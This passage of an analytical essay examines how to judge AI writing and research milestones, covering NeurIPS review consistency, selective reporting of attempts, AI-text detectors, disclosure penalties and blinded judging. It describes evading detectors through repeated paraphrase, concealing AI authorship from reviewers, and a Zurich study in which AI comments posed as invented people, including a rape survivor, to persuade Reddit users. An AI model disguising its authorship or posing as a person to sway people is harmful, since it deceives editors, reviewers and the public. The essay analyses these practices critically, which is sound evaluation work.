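Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) ran the larger experiment as organisers of NeurIPS 2021 and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They duplicated a random 10% of submissions, assigned twice the usual number of reviewers to each of these papers, and split the reviewers at random between the two copies. Neither committee knew that the other existed. The papers' authors learned of the experiment just before their reviews arrived and had to answer each committee separately.

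Of the duplicated papers, 882 were still under review when the first reviews came out. Authors then withdrew 118, and the committees decided on the other 764 as follows.

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 462 |

The committees reached opposite verdicts on 203 of the 882 papers (23%). Two committees accepting papers at random at the same overall rate would have disagreed on 35%. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. On 24 papers, the committees disagreed even though each was unanimous.

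When the organisers asked the people in charge of the disputed papers what had happened, nearly half the answers were that the paper was borderline. In other cases one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

A smaller experiment at NeurIPS in 2014, with 166 papers, gave similar results. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimated from public review scores that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of ICLR papers between 2017 and 2025. The estimate is exploratory, and Huang's method somewhat underestimated disagreement when he checked it against NeurIPS 2021. He found no robust trend over the nine years, so the 2021 figures are probably still a fair guide to large machine-learning conferences.

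### The likelihood ratio of one acceptance

Yamada and colleagues needed a human standard for the automated reviewer in The AI Scientist, so they turned the NeurIPS results into error rates. They treated one committee's verdict as correct, left out the withdrawn papers, and counted how often the other committee got it wrong. It accepted 17% of the papers it should have rejected (96 of 558) and rejected 52% of the papers it should have accepted (107 of 206). It therefore accepted 48% of the good papers, and the likelihood ratio of one acceptance is

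0.48 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 2.8.

A reader who had thought there was a 20% chance that a system could write papers at this level should raise that to about 41% after one acceptance, which is a real increase but far from proof. If withdrawn papers count as rejections, as Beygelzimer and colleagues count them, the false acceptance rate falls to 14.9% and the ratio rises to about 3.3.

A milestone could require more than acceptance, such as selection for a talk or "spotlight", which NeurIPS gives to a few accepted papers. One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for these and the other chose 25, with only three in common. If withdrawals again count as rejections, being chosen has a likelihood ratio of about 4, hardly better than ordinary acceptance, even though the committees chose only 3% of papers for a talk or spotlight. Three papers are too few for a firm estimate, but Beygelzimer and colleagues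 also concluded that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

The automated reviewer shows why a judge's overall accuracy isn't enough. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good papers a judge accepts and the share of bad papers it rejects. The automated reviewer's balanced accuracy on ICLR papers from 2025 was 66%, the same as the NeurIPS committees'. But it accepted 83% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those that ICLR had rejected, a ratio of only about 1.6. If a milestone relied on a lenient judge like this one, each success would provide less evidence, though each failure would provide more.

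### Ten tries and one announcement

Now suppose a developer submits ten papers and announces only that one got in. The probability of at least one acceptance in ten tries is 1 − 0.52¹⁰, or 0.999, for a system whose papers are all good enough, and 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or 0.845, for a system whose papers all fall short. The likelihood ratio is 0.999 ÷ 0.845, about 1.2. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of tries.

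| Papers submitted | At least one accepted, if good enough | At least one accepted, if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.845 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.0 |

The reader who started at 20% would now move only to about 23%. If the developer also admitted that the other nine papers had failed, the ratio would be

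(0.48 ÷ 0.17) × (0.52 ÷ 0.83)⁹ ≈ 0.04,

and the reader should drop to about 1%. The same ten submissions are slight evidence for the system when the developer reports only the success, and strong evidence against it when the developer reports everything. With these error rates, at least four of the ten papers would have to get in before the full record counted in the system's favour.

These figures rest on two assumptions. One is that the tries are independent. A weak system's papers may all share the same fault, and if reviewers reliably notice it, nine more attempts add little to the chance of a lucky acceptance. If such a system's chance after ten tries were still only slightly above its original 17%, while a good system's tries stayed independent, the ratio would be close to 0.999 ÷ 0.17, or about 5.9. But a developer who reads the reviews and adjusts the next paper to please reviewers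 will do better than independent tries would suggest, whether or not the research improves.

The other assumption is that a second committee's verdict can stand in for the quality of a paper. That committee makes mistakes too, so some of the "false" acceptances were probably correct. A rough correction assumes that 26% of the papers deserved acceptance, the average share the committees accepted, and that both committees erred independently at the same rates. To produce the counts in the first table, each committee must have accepted about 68% of the deserving papers and 12% of the rest. One acceptance would then have a ratio of nearly 6, and one announced success in ten tries a ratio of about 1.4. The correction also assumes that some papers simply deserve acceptance. Beygelzimer and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure this objectively, partly because co-authors in a related survey disagreed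 about which of their joint papers was better about a third of the time.

The rejected papers in these calculations are ordinary submissions by researchers, and more than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues. A committee would accept SCIgen's output far less than 17% of the time. One acceptance at NeurIPS is therefore good evidence that a system can write a coherent research paper, but much weaker evidence that its papers are better than those the conference rejects.

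### Three papers at a lenient workshop

The AI Scientist's team sent three papers to a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. Three papers of average quality for that workshop would have had a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) of at least one acceptance. That result therefore can't separate an outstanding system from an average one, since even a system certain to get a paper in would be only 1.03 times as likely to do so (1 ÷ 0.97). It is little better at separating an average system from a weak one. If a weak system's papers each had a 30% chance, at least one of three would get in 66% of the time, so an average system would be only about 1.5 times as likely to succeed.

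Because the team reported all three verdicts, a reader can use the exact result. The average system would get exactly one success in three 19% of the time, and the weak one 44%, so this result is more than twice as likely if the system is weak. The scores weaken this evidence slightly, because the successful paper ranked in the top 45% of submissions. But a headline about the first AI paper to pass peer review would lead most readers to conclude the opposite.

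### Rejections that nobody reports

An outsider could do that calculation for The AI Scientist only because its developers had told the workshop which papers were theirs and then published the outcome. A covert developer's failures look like anyone else's rejected papers. NeurIPS keeps the reviews of rejected papers private unless the authors release them. ICLR publishes them, but a reader can't tell which rejected papers were attempts at a milestone. Outsiders can therefore learn the number of attempts only from the developer, who gains nothing by disclosing the failures.

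Failures can go unreported even if everyone is honest. If ten laboratories with weak systems each submit a single paper, there is still an 84.5% chance that at least one gets in. A laboratory that succeeds can truthfully announce that it did so on its only attempt, while those that fail have nothing to announce. Forecasters waiting for the first success anywhere will see only the lucky laboratories.

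The number of tries may already be large. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the detection company Pangram found several hundred fully AI-generated papers among the submissions to ICLR 2026. If 300 such papers each had a 2% chance of acceptance, at least one would get in 99.8% of the time. A register of attempts, fixed in advance, would let outsiders count one developer's tries, but it couldn't include those of people who never signed up.

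### Dating a success that nobody noticed

A milestone with a concealment requirement has a further difficulty, which is that someone has to reveal the success before anyone can record it. The chance of a recorded success is

P(gatekeeper accepts the work) × P(its origin goes unnoticed at the time) × P(somebody reveals it later).

A better disguise increases the second factor and reduces the chance that an outsider will ever expose the work. If the disguise is perfect, only a confession can put the success on record. If LessWrong moderators featured an AI-written post and its author never disclosed that an AI wrote it, it would look like any other popular post, and the Metaculus question would stay open.

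The question's median forecast of September 2025 could still prove correct, even though that date has passed, if an author admitted in 2028 that an AI had written a post LessWrong featured in September 2025.

When the public learns of a success therefore depends on people's motives. Intology and Autoscience had products to promote and went public within weeks or months. A researcher who used AI to lengthen a publication list has good reason to stay silent for a whole career. The papers that Cyril Labbé traced to SCIgen had been in conference proceedings for up to six years before *Nature* reported them. A confession or exposure shows that AI had the ability by the time the paper was accepted, but not when it first had it. A government that planned to act when the milestone was met would not act until someone confessed or was exposed.

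Careless authors are also more likely to be exposed. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists papers submitted to ICLR 2027 whose authors had left in notes about unfinished results, so an author who deleted such a note would not be listed. One paper describes all its values as "simulated placeholder results" that actual outputs should replace. Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that such notes don't prove that AI was involved, since a person can also forget to replace a placeholder.

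### Undetected by which detector?

"Undetected" also has no meaning without a detector, a setting and a date. In 2026 NeurIPS ran a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments, and required that humans write them. The track's chairs checked submissions with Pangram, an AI-text detector (NeurIPS, 2026). Pangram divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags windows with a probability above 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged.

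With these settings, 28.2% of the submissions scored 100%, and 42.7% scored at least 90%. The chairs worried that a large window might be flagged because of a small amount of AI text, so they repeated the scan with windows of about 100 words. This time, 2.2% of the submissions scored 100%, and 12.7% scored at least 90%. Changing this one setting, with the same papers and the same company, moved about 30% of the submissions below the 90% line.

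Smaller windows also miss more AI text, so neither setting is simply correct. The chairs had ChatGPT generate ten position papers. All ten scored 100% with the default windows, seven reached 90% with the 100-word windows, and none reached 90% with windows of about 50 words. False alarms were rare. None of 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference held before ChatGPT's release, scored even 50%, though a sample of that size can't rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 2%. Emi, writing for Pangram, gives rates of 1 in 10,000 for documents overall and 1 in 100,000 for scientific papers, but these are the vendor's own figures.

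Those tests used undisguised text, so they are the wrong tests for a milestone that rewards disguise. *Beyond Detection* (Marina, Panchenko and Konovalov, 2026) summarises research on evasion. It reports that repeated paraphrasing by a machine cut the score of a detector called DetectGPT from 96.5% to 59.8%. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a random AI text as more machine-like than a random human text, and guessing gives 50%. DetectGPT dates from 2023, so these figures are better evidence of a general weakness than of how the best tools of 2026 perform. The paper also cites a study in which every detector except Pangram did poorly against evasion.

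Detection also has a theoretical limit. Total variation distance measures how much two sets of texts differ, from 0 (statistically identical) to 1 (no overlap). According to a proof that Marina and colleagues cite, when the distance between AI and human writing is below 0.2, even the best possible detector will score below 70% on the ranking measure. For now, people who use chatbots heavily may do better than most software. In another study that Marina and colleagues cite, five such readers voting together misjudged only one of 300 articles, and paraphrasing didn't mislead them. The same limit will apply to those readers if the gap between AI and human writing keeps closing.

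| Test | Kind of error | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, 159 human papers from 2022 | False alarm (score of 50% or more) | 0 | NeurIPS |
| Pangram, documents in general | False alarm | 1 in 10,000 | Emi |
| Pangram, 10 ChatGPT papers, default windows | Miss (score below 90%) | 0 of 10 | NeurIPS |
| The same papers, 100-word windows | Miss (score below 90%) | 3 of 10 | NeurIPS |
| The same papers, 50-word windows | Miss (score below 90%) | 10 of 10 | NeurIPS |
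| DetectGPT, after repeated paraphrasing | AI text ranked below human text | About 40%, up from 3.5% | Marina and colleagues |
| Five experienced readers, majority vote | Any misjudgement | 1 of 300 | Marina and colleagues |

The LessWrong post *An analysis of AI generated content* notes that Pangram, a detector of AI text, measures only writing style. Even an error-free detector of this kind wouldn't show who did the research. A paper may score as 100% AI-written because a scientist had a chatbot write up a year of laboratory work, while a paper reporting an AI system's discovery may score 0% because a developer rewrote it in their own words.

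Venues also differ in what they do with a detector's score. The NeurIPS chairs rejected 77 position papers solely because they scored at least 90%. For another 123, they asked for a version history showing that people had developed the substance. According to Plagiarism Today, ICLR has said that it won't base decisions solely on detectors and passes suspicious papers to its area chairs. Reiter (2026), in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, calls it bad practice to reject a paper as AI-written purely because of a detector. So the same paper could count as detected at one venue and undetected at another, even with the same score.

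### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

The reviewers may be using AI too. After authors complained about their ICLR 2026 reviews, Pangram downloaded every public review and ran a newer program, EditLens, which sorts text into five categories, from fully human-written through three degrees of AI editing to fully AI-generated. Emi reports that EditLens classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

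As a control, Pangram ran the same program on reviews from ICLR 2022, which reviewers wrote before ChatGPT existed. According to Plagiarism Today, the program marked none of the more than 10,000 reviews as fully AI-generated and only 12 as AI-edited to any degree. With no reviews wrongly marked as fully AI-generated in 10,000, the true rate of such false alarms is very probably below 3 in 10,000, which would account for about 23 of the 75,800 reviews in 2026. The overall figure could therefore hold even if the error rate were much higher than Pangram reports.

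The control can't show how well EditLens distinguishes a fully generated review from one that a person drafted and a chatbot rewrote, because nobody in 2022 was producing either kind. It also can't account for reviewers who may have picked up a chatbot's phrasing since then. Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits from alarming results, though it did publish them for authors and reviewers to check.

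ICLR papers had about four reviews each, so if the AI-generated reviews were spread evenly, 61% of papers received at least one. When such a conference accepts an AI-written paper "undetected", it isn't clear whom the paper fooled, since some of the reviewers may hardly have read it. Scores in fully AI-generated reviews also averaged 4.4, against 4.1 in human ones, which makes acceptance slightly easier.

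Papers with more AI-generated text received lower scores in the same data. Emi suggests that less thought went into them. Reviewers may instead have recognised the style and marked the papers down for it. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, and a concealment requirement mixes the same two factors, the quality of a paper and whether reviewers recognise it as AI-written.

### A denial at The Martello Journal

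In *We Got Hosed* (2026), The Martello Journal, a literary journal, apologises for publishing a piece that its editors now believe was AI-generated. On 30 November 2026, anonymous correspondents who described themselves as academics wrote to accuse a prize-winning contributor of relying on AI for much of their work. The editors reread the piece and recognised habits common in AI writing. They then ran it through two detectors, Pangram and Winston, on its own and mixed with human writing. Both detectors gave it a 100% probability of being AI-generated.

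The contributor denied it. They had no notes or drafts to show, suggested a grammar checker might be responsible, and asked the journal to withdraw the piece to spare them a public backlash. The editors refused and also declined to name the contributor. Their guidelines had not forbidden AI, and they conceded they could not be entirely certain.

The editors argued that two detectors with tiny false alarm rates were extraordinarily unlikely to agree by mistake on piece after piece. That would be true if the mistakes were independent. But a person whose natural style resembles a chatbot's could set off both detectors with every story, and the accusers may have noticed this contributor because of such a style. Suppose the chance that the contributor used AI was 10% before the tests, and that a detector never misses AI text. If its false alarm rate is 0.1%, a positive result raises that chance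 to 99%. If its false alarm rate for writers with this style is 10%, a positive result raises the chance only to 53%.

The grammar checker is a weak explanation, at least if it only corrected the text. When the NeurIPS chairs had a chatbot proofread or lightly edit human passages, Pangram flagged none of them. But they used only ten passages, all from academic papers, so the result may not apply to literary prose. The lack of drafts counts somewhat against the contributor, although many writers overwrite a single file. The editors are probably right, but a forecaster deciding whether a milestone had been met would need stronger evidence.

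Suppose the milestone was for a literary journal to publish an AI-written piece without knowing it. The journal published the piece, and its editors didn't know of any AI use. Judging whether AI wrote it depends on the results of two detectors and the word of somebody whose career is at stake. If the accusers are right about the contributor's other work, AI had already met the same milestone with several prize juries and journals, and nobody recorded it.

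The editors say the piece succeeded because it suited their tastes and beliefs so well that they overlooked flaws they might otherwise have caught, not because it was better than human work. They suspect that the AI had drawn on their previous editions. The editors who accepted Sokal's hoax article had made a similar mistake thirty years before.

### Questioning authors at TMLR

Shah, an editor-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), tried asking authors instead of testing their text. *AI代写论文露馅* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes this in detail. In August 2026 he picked ten submissions that he was about to reject without sending them to reviewers, and invited the authors to talk to him first. One withdrew the paper, one was too busy, and one made an appointment but didn't turn up.

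That left seven papers. Three had a single author who could not answer basic questions, such as what problem the paper addressed or where it supported a claim in its abstract, and who had no absent colleague to blame. Three others had authors who could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details. Only one paper's authors answered everything, and that paper had a serious error in a main result. Shah rejected all ten papers but allowed that one to be resubmitted after corrections. Two people who had failed the basic questions later emailed written answers, which Pangram scored as 100% AI.

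Shah drew a tiny sample from papers already heading for rejection, so it can't show how common such authors are at TMLR. The work also took him 20 to 25 hours. But it does show that a person can submit a paper without understanding it, which no score for writing style would have revealed.

An interview is still a poor test of whether an AI did the work. An author might fail because a co-author or paid ghostwriter did it, and an author who had carefully studied an AI system's paper could pass. Intology's staff checked Zochi's results and replied to its ACL reviewers, so they would presumably have answered Shah's questions easily. Shah wanted to know whether authors could take responsibility for work under their names, not to catch AI use as such. He used language models himself to help him read the papers.

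Shah and three colleagues have since built an automated version called greCAPTCHA, which generates questions from a paper and marks the author's answers. In a test, 31 researchers answered questions about a paper of their own and an unfamiliar one. When a score on an author's own paper was compared with a score on an unfamiliar one, the first was higher 90% of the time. One participant had a chatbot explain the whole unfamiliar paper beforehand and still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own. But even at the system's best setting the error rate was about 20%, so roughly one genuine author in five might fail. Some participants complained about rigid marking, and others worried that the test would penalise people who type slowly or are less fluent in English.

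TMLR has decided to use greCAPTCHA anyway. From January 2027, some submitting authors will have to take a greCAPTCHA interview before their papers go to full review, according to TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026). The journal had already limited people who submit only single-author papers to two a year, which also limits a covert developer's attempts under one name. An undetected acceptance at TMLR will therefore be harder to get in 2027 than it was in early 2026, even for an AI system that hasn't changed.

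## Judging AI work blind, with the judges' consent

The best argument for requiring concealment is the disclosure penalty. If judges score work lower than it deserves because the developer declared AI's role, a milestone that relies on open submission makes AI look less capable than it is. The evidence supports this argument for creative writing and for papers that an AI produced alone, but it is much weaker for other kinds of work.

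### What a label costs

In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 preregistered experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. They kept each text the same and changed only what readers believed about its author. Readers gave lower ratings when they believed an AI had written the text or helped a person write it, apparently because it seemed less authentic. Raj stressed in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that the experiments don't show how good AI writing is, since the writing never varied.

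In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) showed 556 people pairs of passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given style, such as Cockney or a sonnet. People chose the AI's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with truthful labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped. A milestone that required readers to prefer the AI's version more than half the time would have been met in the blind test but missed with truthful labels. Queneau's fame may explain part of the shift, because the label named him. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels, but only on AI judges.

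Those AI judges, 13 language models, reacted to the original labels more strongly than people did. They chose the AI's passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with truthful labels and 64.1% with swapped ones. Replacing human judges with AI therefore doesn't remove the penalty for work labeled as AI.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed data from a poetry experiment and found similar results. Readers scored the same poems 0.81 points lower on a seven-point scale when told that an AI had written them than when told that a person had. Readers who were told nothing rated the AI's poems 1.12 points above the human ones. Truthful labels would therefore have cut the AI's lead to about 0.3 points.

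Lower ratings don't always change what people do. Abel, of Bowdoin College, gave 654 people a short story labelled as either human-written or AI-generated. People rated the story lower when it was labelled as AI-generated, but they spent as much time reading it and were willing to give as much money and effort to finish it. Disclosing AI authorship may therefore lower results less on a milestone based on sales or readership than on one based on ratings.

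The evidence on factual writing is mixed. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust even among people who already suspected it. But *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a systematic review of journalism studies, found that most effects on credibility were absent or depended on the circumstances. In *Man vs. machine*, an experiment in eleven countries, readers of research blog content did not distrust AI text when they learned its source.

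In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 readers with a background in machine learning to rate abstracts written by a person, edited by a language model or generated by one. Readers who knew the origin rated all three kinds higher than readers who had to guess, the reverse of a penalty for disclosure. The sample was small, and an abstract is only a summary of research that people had done.

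### AI reviewers and the AI-use statement

*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for research milestones. The researchers took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the section in which authors state how they used AI. The stated use ranged from none, through help with writing, code or research and an AI agent that planned and ran the experiments, to an AI that did everything. Six AI reviewers wrote or filled in 23,652 reviews, rating the papers from 0 to 10.

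None of the six reviewers rated a paper significantly lower for AI help with writing, code or research. Scores differed from the "no AI" version by −0.07 to +0.13 points. Three reviewers, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, penalised the agent, by 0.11 to 0.48 points. All six penalised the AI that did everything, by 0.22 to 4.12 points.

Even a small penalty can change decisions. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts 27.4% of papers based on a single AI reviewer's assessment. When one accepted paper disclosed an agent's role, the three AI reviewers that penalised agents were 8 to 18 percentage points more likely to reject it than if they had reviewed it again without the disclosure.

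The penalty could be reasonable caution about experiments that an AI ran. Leysen and colleagues reply that reviewers with such doubts should examine the code and data, whereas these reviewers lowered their ratings without checking either. That is a fair answer for the agent, because its statement said that the authors had reviewed each step. It is less convincing for the AI that did everything. That was the only statement of AI use in which the authors took no responsibility for the paper, and some of the penalty may reflect this.

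Leysen and colleagues know of no study that tests whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. A developer who hides AI's role from human referees to avoid a lower rating is therefore relying on evidence about stories, poems and AI reviewers.

### Why so few authors disclose

If disclosing AI use lowers a work's score, authors have a reason not to disclose it. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that declared using AI for writing. The disclosure rate was rising but had reached only 0.43% in early 2025, when about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that declared it. About 70% of the 5,114 journals they examined had an AI policy, nearly always one that required disclosure. AI text spread just as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without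 one.

He and Bu suggest that authors may not know the rules, may be unsure how much use they have to declare, or may fear for their reputations. They didn't ask the authors, so these are conjectures, but the second has support. Mohapatra (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found that the policies of leading computer science venues leave much unspecified. The paper also compares a survey of 109 researchers with 13,867 disclosure statements from two conferences. The researchers thought it less necessary to disclose help with writing, yet authors often disclosed it.

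More authors answer a question about AI use when it is compulsory. Leysen and colleagues report that 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026 included an AI-use statement, and ICLR made the section mandatory for 2027. The researchers read 160 of the 2027 statements. No authors denied using AI, and 24 statements described an AI doing research work largely on its own. But many of the 160 were vague. "Assist with writing this paper" could mean correcting the grammar or producing most of the paper.

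### Hiding the label from a judge who knows

The disclosure penalty is a good reason to withhold the label from the person who scores the work, but that person doesn't have to believe that a human made every item. Turing's interrogator, for example, knew that a machine was taking part. Leysen and colleagues suggest that a conference could collect AI-use statements without showing them to an AI reviewer. It could also withhold the statements from human reviewers, provided it told them it was doing so.

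Consented blinding turns this into a test with five steps.

1. The organiser invites judges, tells them that the pool contains AI work and says when they will learn which items it was. Only those who say yes take part.
2. The organiser collects human and AI items that answer the same brief, and puts them in the same format. A rule published beforehand determines which of the system's outputs go in. Otherwise the developer can submit a few excellent drafts out of hundreds.
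3. Each judge gets a random mix in random order and scores quality on a fixed scale, with a written description of each score. Nobody asks the judges to guess the origin, since a reader hunting for machines may overlook the argument.
4. When all the scores are in, the organiser locks them and reveals the origins.
5. The organiser compares the average scores of the AI and human items, using a method and a pass mark published in advance.

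A system earns no credit here just for passing as human. If it writes "I am an AI" in its acknowledgements, it breaks the blinding but doesn't automatically fail.

The trial in *The AI Scientist-v2* partly followed this approach, since reviewers could opt out but did not have to opt in. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, came closer to the scoring procedure. They recruited experts to edit abstracts for an imaginary conference and other experts to accept or reject the edited abstracts, with payments that rewarded careful work. The reviewers didn't know the source of each abstract, and their decisions did not depend on whether an AI or a person had written the first draft. Because people edited the abstracts before review, the result is evidence about AI drafts revised by humans.

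### How many items a test needs

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its system writes short research papers as well as doctoral students do. Judges score each paper from 1 to 10. The papers' real quality has a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1 point, and each judge's score adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. All these figures are invented. If *k* judges score each paper and the laboratory averages their scores, the variance of a paper's average is

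σ² = 1² + 2² ÷ *k*.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* points between the AI and human papers, at the usual 5% significance level, the laboratory needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 × σ² ÷ *d*²

papers of each kind.

| True difference | 1 judge per paper | 2 judges per paper | 4 judges per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 79 | 48 | 32 |
| 0.5 points | 314 | 189 | 126 |
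| 0.25 points | 1,256 | 754 | 503 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many papers. Having more judges score each paper reduces the number of papers needed but takes more of the judges' time in total. Detecting a one-point difference takes 158 papers with one judge each, or 64 papers with four judges each, which is 256 scores. A laboratory that can easily generate AI papers still has to find as many human ones, so it may prefer to use more judges.

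Suppose the laboratory chooses 48 papers of each kind and two judges per paper. The AI's papers average 5.6 and the students' 6.1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.2 to +0.2, so the laboratory could truthfully report no significant difference even though the AI's papers might be more than a point worse. A milestone should instead state the largest acceptable shortfall, perhaps half a point, and require the whole interval to lie above −0.5. With 189 papers of each kind and a difference of −0.1, the interval would run from −0.45 to +0.25, and the system would pass.

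The AI Scientist's workshop had roughly three AI papers and forty human ones, with three reviews each. On the same assumptions, a comparison of that size would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 2.6 points.

The formula also assumes that judges' errors are independent. A harsh judge breaks this assumption by lowering every score they give. If each judge scores equal numbers of AI and human papers, the harshness cancels out when the organiser compares the two groups.

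### Judges who recognise the style

Most judges are bad at guessing who wrote something. In Akpinar and colleagues' study, readers chose between three possible origins and were right in 35 of 98 cases, about what chance would produce. But a panel of heavy chatbot users, like the five that Marina and colleagues mention, would recognize AI writing too often for the judging to be blind.

The organiser can check whether the blinding worked by asking judges to guess each item's origin once their scores are locked. If they do no better than chance, they probably didn't recognise the AI's style. The guesses are less useful for learning whether suspicion lowered the scores, because liking a work also affects the guess. Chen and colleagues analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was by a human or an AI. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call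 a picture human work when it was their favourite, and the effect was similar for AI and human pictures. In the poetry data, 230 people rated each poem before guessing its author, and each extra rating point made a guess of "human" 11.5 percentage points more likely.

A judge who thinks a paper is poor may guess "AI" for that reason. To measure how much judges penalise work they know is AI-made, the organiser can show a second group of judges the same items with truthful labels and compare the two sets of scores, much as Haverals and Martin did. The organiser can also have one copy-editor put every item into the same house style, so that judges are less likely to recognise the AI work.

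### Suspicion that spreads to human work

Telling judges that the pool contains AI work may make them distrust everything in it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes a "Replicant Effect", in which trust in AI-written content falls when people believe they are seeing a mix of AI-generated and human work. Trust in human work may fall too. In Akpinar and colleagues' study, readers' average trust in human-written abstracts, on a scale from −2 to 2, was 0.78 when they knew the origin and 0.38 when they had to guess. For fully AI-generated abstracts, the figures were 0.54 and 0.51.

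An organiser should therefore compare the AI's scores with those of human items in the same pool, never with a pass mark taken from ordinary reviewing. Even that comparison could favour the AI if suspicion lowers the scores of human work more than those of AI work, as it seems to have done in this small study. To check, another group of judges can score only the human items, knowing that people wrote them all. The difference between these scores and the ones the same items received in the mixed pool shows how much suspicion lowered the human scores.

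Volunteers may also differ from the judges a milestone is meant to represent. In the picture test, 47% of the people most hostile to AI art chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, compared with 60% of those most favourable to it, even though none of the pictures were labelled. The organiser can recruit from a conference's ordinary reviewers, ask their opinions of AI after they have scored the work, and report results separately for those hostile and those favourable to AI.

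### Human work that isn't entirely human

A comparison with "human" papers means little if a chatbot helped write them, and the ICLR statements show how common that has become. Akpinar and colleagues avoided the problem by using papers posted between October 2019 and October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. But judges may find old papers dated or know them already, and Akpinar and colleagues had to discard two responses because a reader recognised the paper.

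A more expensive remedy is to commission new work and pay the writers to keep a full version history. The organiser can also change the question to how the AI working alone compares with people using their usual tools, which is often what a forecaster wants to know. But the milestone then has to specify that people may use those tools, because matching a student who uses a chatbot is harder than matching one who doesn't.

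### Agents4Science

A venue can also deal with the penalty by giving every paper the same label. Agents4Science, held online on 22 October 2025, required an AI as the main author of every paper. A shared label can't put one paper at a disadvantage against the others, although it may lower scores overall.

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) is the organisers' account of the conference. The conference received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models reviewed the other 253. A human expert then assessed each of the 79 highest-scoring papers without seeing the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48, or 19% of the complete submissions.

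Authors had to report how much of the work AI did at each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results and writing the paper. For each stage they chose one of four bands, from at least 95% human to at least 95% AI. This describes AI's role far more precisely than the label "AI-written", though it depends on the authors' honesty.

Papers in the top AI band at all four stages made up 23.3% of complete submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues infer that better papers tended to involve people more. But about 7 of 59 such papers were accepted, compared with about 41 of the other 194, and that gap could easily be due to chance. Papers with mostly AI work at every stage made up nearly the same share of accepted papers (55.3%) as of submissions (56.7%).

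The AI reviewers disagreed widely. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5's scores averaged 2.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.2. Gemini's scores differed from the human experts' by an average of 2.7 points, and it called one paper "technically flawless" even though a human reviewer suspected the paper of showing only its positive results. No human saw the papers that the AI reviewers ranked lower, so some good ones may have been missed. Only 44% of the complete submissions passed an automated check for suspicious references.

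An acceptance at Agents4Science therefore shows that a paper did well against other AI-led papers, but not how it compares with human research, because the conference had no human papers. It would have been an example of consented blinding if the organisers had included some and hidden each paper's origin from reviewers who had agreed to this. The organisers did publish every submission, review and checklist.

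### Reddit users who never agreed

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. They relied on the usual excuse for secrecy, that people behave differently when they know about a test. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they posted more than 1,700 AI-generated comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people, although the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. They told the moderators only after collecting their data, and the moderators told the users in April 2025.

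Some comments claimed experiences that no machine could have had. One account posed as a rape survivor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model first estimated the user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts. The instructions to the model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

According to a draft of the results, the AI changed minds at three to six times the human rate. That figure doesn't isolate the quality of the AI's arguments, because readers may have been swayed by sympathy or respect for an invented survivor. The persona in Jones and Bergen's Turing test similarly raised GPT-4.5's score. Secrecy made the setting more realistic, but it also let the false identities affect the result.

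The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. The experiment used the time and trust of thousands of people without producing a finished paper for other researchers to examine.

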